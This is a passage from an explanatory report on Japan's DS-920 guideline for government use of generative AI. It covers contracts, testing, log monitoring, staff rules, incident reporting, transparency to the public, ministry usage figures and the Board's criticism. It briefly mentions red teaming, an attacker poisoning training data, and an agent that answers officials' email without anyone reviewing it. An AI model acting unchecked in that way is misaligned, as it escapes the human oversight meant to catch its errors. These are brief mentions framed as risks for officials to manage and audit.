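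Planners can reduce the burden while keeping the protection. A small trial with no confidential information does not need every item, and a company that wins the trial contract can prepare the remaining documents before bidding for the full system. Planners can also accept a short incident plan from a small firm if the plan lists the people responsible and explains how to stop the service.

Data on how many startups bid for ministries' AI projects, and why others did not, would help show whether the checklist keeps small companies out. The procurement reform panel of October and November 2026 evaluated general reforms of IT purchasing, not DS-920, so its findings are not evidence about the checklist.

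### "Reasonable" and "in principle"

Much of the guideline depends on these two expressions, which cause different problems. "In principle" lets officials leave out a requirement that does not suit the project. Neither edition tells the planner to record why, so a reviewer who finds a baseline item missing may not know whether the planner judged it unnecessary or forgot it.

The guideline is also inconsistent about how binding the contract checklist is. The checklist's notes describe the items as required in principle, but under the main text of both editions, planners need only "consider" including them. A planner under time pressure could therefore omit the incident clause without clearly breaking the guideline. The Digital Agency may notice the omission when it reviews the project, but would have little basis for objecting.

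The word "reasonable" causes trouble later if the planner copies it into the contract. After a serious failure, the ministry may think it reasonable to see the full logs and the system's built-in instructions, while the supplier may regard these as trade secrets. The ministry would then have to negotiate or go to court while still trying to find the cause. It can prevent this by agreeing specific terms before signing. The contract can list the records the supplier must keep, set a deadline for handing them over and name the officials who may see them in confidence. A supplier will accept such terms more readily while it is still competing for the work.

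## Running the system, reporting failures and answering to the public

Before release, the planner has to test the system the supplier has delivered. The planner writes test scenarios that suit its purpose and checks that the system runs reliably and gives answers of the expected quality. The guideline's examples include looking for biased answers, answers that would be unacceptable in the field concerned, and departures from the specification. Another example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Members of the public may help test a system intended for public use.

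Neither edition sets a pass mark for quality. The planner decides what quality to expect and then judges whether the system has reached it, perhaps with a launch date already announced. A planner who writes down the required results before testing will find it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

The planner also writes rules and instructions for the particular system, covering its purpose, what data people may enter, its known limits and whom to contact in an emergency. Users must also be told that the ministry may collect their logins and prompts and the system's answers.

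If staff can build their own agents on the system, version 2.0 lets the planner either restrict agents that act without anyone checking the output or require staff to report them before use. Staff may report to the provider first, but the report has to reach the CAIO. According to the Digital Agency's minutes, in March 2026 the secretariat gave the Advisory Board the example of an agent that connects to an official's email and answers messages nobody has read.

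### Monitoring after release

The provider takes over once the system is in use and checks it mainly by sampling the logged prompts and answers. The provider looks for poor or biased answers, prompts unrelated to work, and personal or confidential data that should not be there. User surveys can cover the same points. Since the revision, planners have had to make sure that the system logs inputs, outputs and access.

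The guideline doesn't say how many conversations to read, and a small sample can easily miss serious errors. If one answer in a hundred is seriously wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no such answer. The provider would need to read about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise the error.

Version 2.0 requires the provider to check quality, bias, security and any change in cost before users get a major new version of a model, or a model that has had extensive further training. The 2025 rules for providers did not mention updates, although the procurement checklist required suppliers to reduce the risks from them. The simplest check is probably to repeat the planner's original tests and compare the answers. The new duty covers only major updates, but smaller updates could also make answers worse.

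The provider must also respond to infringements of other people's rights. The Digital Agency warns in version 2.0 that a ministry may be more likely to face liability if it fails to act on an infringement it knew about or could have known about.

Under the revision, the ordinary audits of government IT also cover the risks particular to AI systems. Each ministry's central IT management office carries out these audits, and the CAIO now helps. They should check, among other things, whether high-risk projects have applied their promised safeguards. Sharing useful findings with the Board is "desirable" but not required.

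In June 2026 the government asked these same offices to give project teams more help from the planning stage. A project team can't adequately plan for data management and security on its own, according to the Digital Agency's slides, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026). The teams probably need this help, but an office may end up auditing a project it helped to plan.

### The rules for staff

Each ministry's CAIO writes its rules for staff from a template in Annex 2. Officials remain accountable for decisions that rely on AI output. They should use only material they can explain themselves, rewording it if necessary, and leave out anything they are unsure about.

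Officials check the accuracy, sources and facts of AI output as far as the risk requires. A summary for a colleague who will read the original needs less checking than a letter telling someone that they do not qualify for a payment. Officials must also check that the output is fair and neutral, and correct or delete anything that isn't.

The template lets officials enter personal information only if the system's rules allow it, and only as much as the task needs. Officials also have to confirm that the supplier will not use the information for machine learning, because the ministry might otherwise break the personal information law. Ordinary users cannot verify this, so in practice the provider has to state in the instructions whether the supplier does so.

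Kawasaki, the parliamentary vice-minister for digital affairs, worried at the March meeting that human checking would become unmanageable, and suggested that systems could block forbidden prompts automatically. A filter would miss some confidential text, but it would not depend on every official remembering the rule.

Most of the new staff rules in version 2.0 concern intellectual property. Officials should avoid prompts that refer to a particular work or person, and search online for similar material before publishing a picture. They should try to keep their prompts so that the ministry can show it did not base the picture on someone else's work.

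The public records law also covers AI-assisted documents. The template cites a February 2025 Cabinet Office notice, under which a document made with AI, such as draft minutes of a council meeting, becomes an official record if the ministry holds it for organisational use. Version 2.0 adds that chat prompts and answers may also become records if staff share them within the organisation.

A private chat that shapes a policy paper might not count as a record, even though the paper itself would. For example, an official might ask a system to compare three policy options, then use its reasoning in the paper without sharing the conversation. The system's logs could preserve that conversation for as long as the ministry keeps them.

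### A risk case from complaint to report

Version 2.0 gives seven examples of risk cases, and one concerns speech transcription. Suppose an official uses a transcription tool to write the minutes of a council meeting. The tool mishears a word, and the published minutes record a member as supporting a plan that she opposed. She complains to the official. The case would then go through these steps:

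1. The official promptly tells the CAIO if the case is particularly serious. For other problems with the tool, the official contacts its provider.
2. The CAIO and the provider lead the response, which depends on how serious the case is. Here they would correct the minutes, and might check other transcripts or suspend the tool.
3. The CAIO reports to the Board's secretariat when the case occurs, and again after the response. The secretariat collects cases from all the ministries and gives advice where needed.
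4. If the cause is unclear, the ministry considers asking the supplier for data or carrying out an audit, which is why the contract should provide for both.

A risk case may also be a security incident. For example, if an attacker corrupts the training data and the system starts to produce biased answers, the security and AI teams work together, generally following the ministry's existing procedure for security incidents. A leak of personal data similarly follows the ministry's procedure for leaks.

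Serious cases could easily go unreported. A failure counts as a risk case only if it is potentially serious, and under the template, staff report only the "particularly serious" ones. The guideline also sets no deadline in hours or days for the CAIO's report.

Four of the seven examples involve someone outside complaining, objecting or asking the ministry to stop. But people can report a problem as an AI failure only if they know AI was involved. If the council member didn't know about the transcription tool, she would just report a mistake in the minutes, and the ministry might correct it without looking for the same fault elsewhere.

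### What the public can find out

Accountability under DS-920 is mostly within government. Citizens have a much smaller role and get most of their information when they use a system themselves.

If the general public uses a system, the procurement checklist requires that people can distinguish its output from information from a human. The Digital Agency's 2025 checklist applied this requirement to use by "citizens and others" outside the ministries, while version 2.0 applies it to use by "unspecified" outsiders. A planner who treats registered citizens as specified outsiders, as in the guideline's example of a search service, may therefore leave out the AI label. Including it would be safer, since people who register on a website may still not know that a machine wrote the answer.

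The planner must give users, including citizens who use a public system, important information in a form they can easily find and understand. The guideline suggests including foreseeable risks, test results and past risk cases, but these are only examples, so a ministry could comply without publishing its test results. For systems open to the general public, version 2.0 adds that it is desirable to have suitable terms of use and to obtain each user's consent. The revision history describes this as an addition on obtaining consent, which makes the provision sound firmer than it is.

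People who do not use a system themselves may learn nothing. An official might use AI to summarise an application and then refuse it, and the applicant would see only the refusal. The main text and the staff rules of both editions contain no duty to:

- publish a list of a ministry's AI systems
- publish a risk assessment
- tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them
- offer an appeal because AI was involved

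Other laws may let the applicant challenge the refusal. But an applicant who didn't know about the AI summary would have no reason to ask whether it left something out. The ministries already compile lists of their systems for the Board, so publishing a basic version of those lists would take little extra work.

The government also withholds several supporting documents from the public, including the intellectual property sheet, the notes on terms of use for public services, and the names of recommended evaluation tools and benchmarks. In its March 2026 slides, the Digital Agency also planned a collection of good examples to share within government. There is some reason to keep the benchmarks private, because suppliers might otherwise tune their systems to pass them. The case for withholding the notes on terms of use seems weaker, since they concern what citizens will be asked to accept.

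### The record up to December 2025

The secretariat publishes summaries of the ministries' periodic reports. The Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026) gives figures for the end of September 2025, and the agency's next summary covers the end of December.

| | End of September 2025 | End of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries using generative AI | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Ministries using it throughout the organisation | 17 | 18 |
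| Projects reported | 306 | 319 |
| Projects in use | 275 | 282 |
| Staff projects handling level 2 or personal data | 58 of 295 | 81 of 306 |
| Projects with users outside government | 10 | 10 |
| Risk cases | 0 | 0 |

In September, all 25 ministries were using AI, and about 90% of reported projects were already in use. Both figures are sometimes cited as the level of use, but neither measures how many officials used AI. In December, about two thirds of the staff projects served a single division or a smaller group.

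The number of projects with sensitive data grew by 40% in three months, which the Agency called a slight rise. Six of the December projects used level 2 data to train a model further, up from three in September. The revision removed the question about sensitive data from the high-risk assessment while such use was growing.

The absence of reported risk cases is weak evidence that the systems are safe. Some of the more than 280 projects in use surely produced false answers, though perhaps none had serious effects, since most were general chat tools for staff. Ministries may also have missed some cases, because the detailed rules on risk cases did not fully apply until April 2026. Meanwhile, the secretariat had simplified the reporting form, so ministries now enter only the number of risk cases and no longer give details. The CAIO's separate report on each case should still include them.

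The public can't tell how many high-risk projects the Board has reviewed, because the page on them is withheld from both summaries. In March 2026 the secretariat told the Board only that there were still few. All ten projects with outside users would have been rated high-risk on the 2025 sheet, although the CAIO could decide otherwise. Publishing the number of reviews and the advice the Board usually gives would show whether its main safeguard is working, without identifying any project.

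### Gennai

The Digital Agency opened Gennai to all its staff in May 2025. That August, it reported that about 950 of them, or four in five, had used the service more than 65,000 times in total by the end of July. This is about 70 uses each, or slightly more than one per working day. The figures show that staff found the service worth trying, but they do not measure how often its answers were right.

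One of Gennai's tools searches past answers given in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Officials draft many of the answers ministers give there and need to know what the government has said before. The tool can help them find the relevant passage quickly, but they should read the original because a wrong summary could lead a minister to misstate the government's position. Drafting these answers may also be work that the government must be able to explain in detail, in which case the revised assessment sheet would rate this use high-risk even with careful checking.

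The Digital Agency's January 2026 slides quote an instruction that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai from May. If 100,000 people used it as often as the Agency's staff did, they would use it more than two million times a month. The provider could review only a tiny fraction of these uses, and would probably need automatic checks to choose which ones.

If Gennai failed seriously, the Agency would lead the response as the provider, together with the CAIO of the ministry concerned, and would then receive the report as the Board's secretariat. The Board could provide an independent check only if its outside members saw the case themselves.

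### Criticism from the Board

There is little independent evaluation of how DS-920 works in practice. The most detailed criticism on record comes from the Board's members, who have seen more than the public has but also helped shape the guideline.

At the March meeting, Torisawa said the periodic reports were not detailed enough to show what the government should do next, and wanted the secretariat to move from counting projects to analysing them. The December data support this criticism. Ministries had left the type of output blank for 68 of the 319 projects, and the published slides list 42 discontinued projects without explaining why they ended. Torisawa accepted that more detailed reports might burden the ministries, and the secretariat promised to consider improving the information on uses, systems and models.

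Yoshinaga wanted the reports to distinguish between gathering information and making policy, because false information could do more harm in policy work. Naganuma feared that CAIOs in different ministries would judge serious effects differently. The secretariat replied that the AI consultation desk keeps these differences from becoming too large, and that it would consider more detailed criteria as cases accumulate. The desk can limit the differences only in projects that ministries bring to it.

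Nabatame suggested telling the public what ministries had gained from AI. The published examples are mostly targets, such as cutting drafting time by 30% or search time by half. He warned that organisations often absorb the time saved without any visible benefit. The secretariat said it had seen this too and was still working out how to measure and present results.
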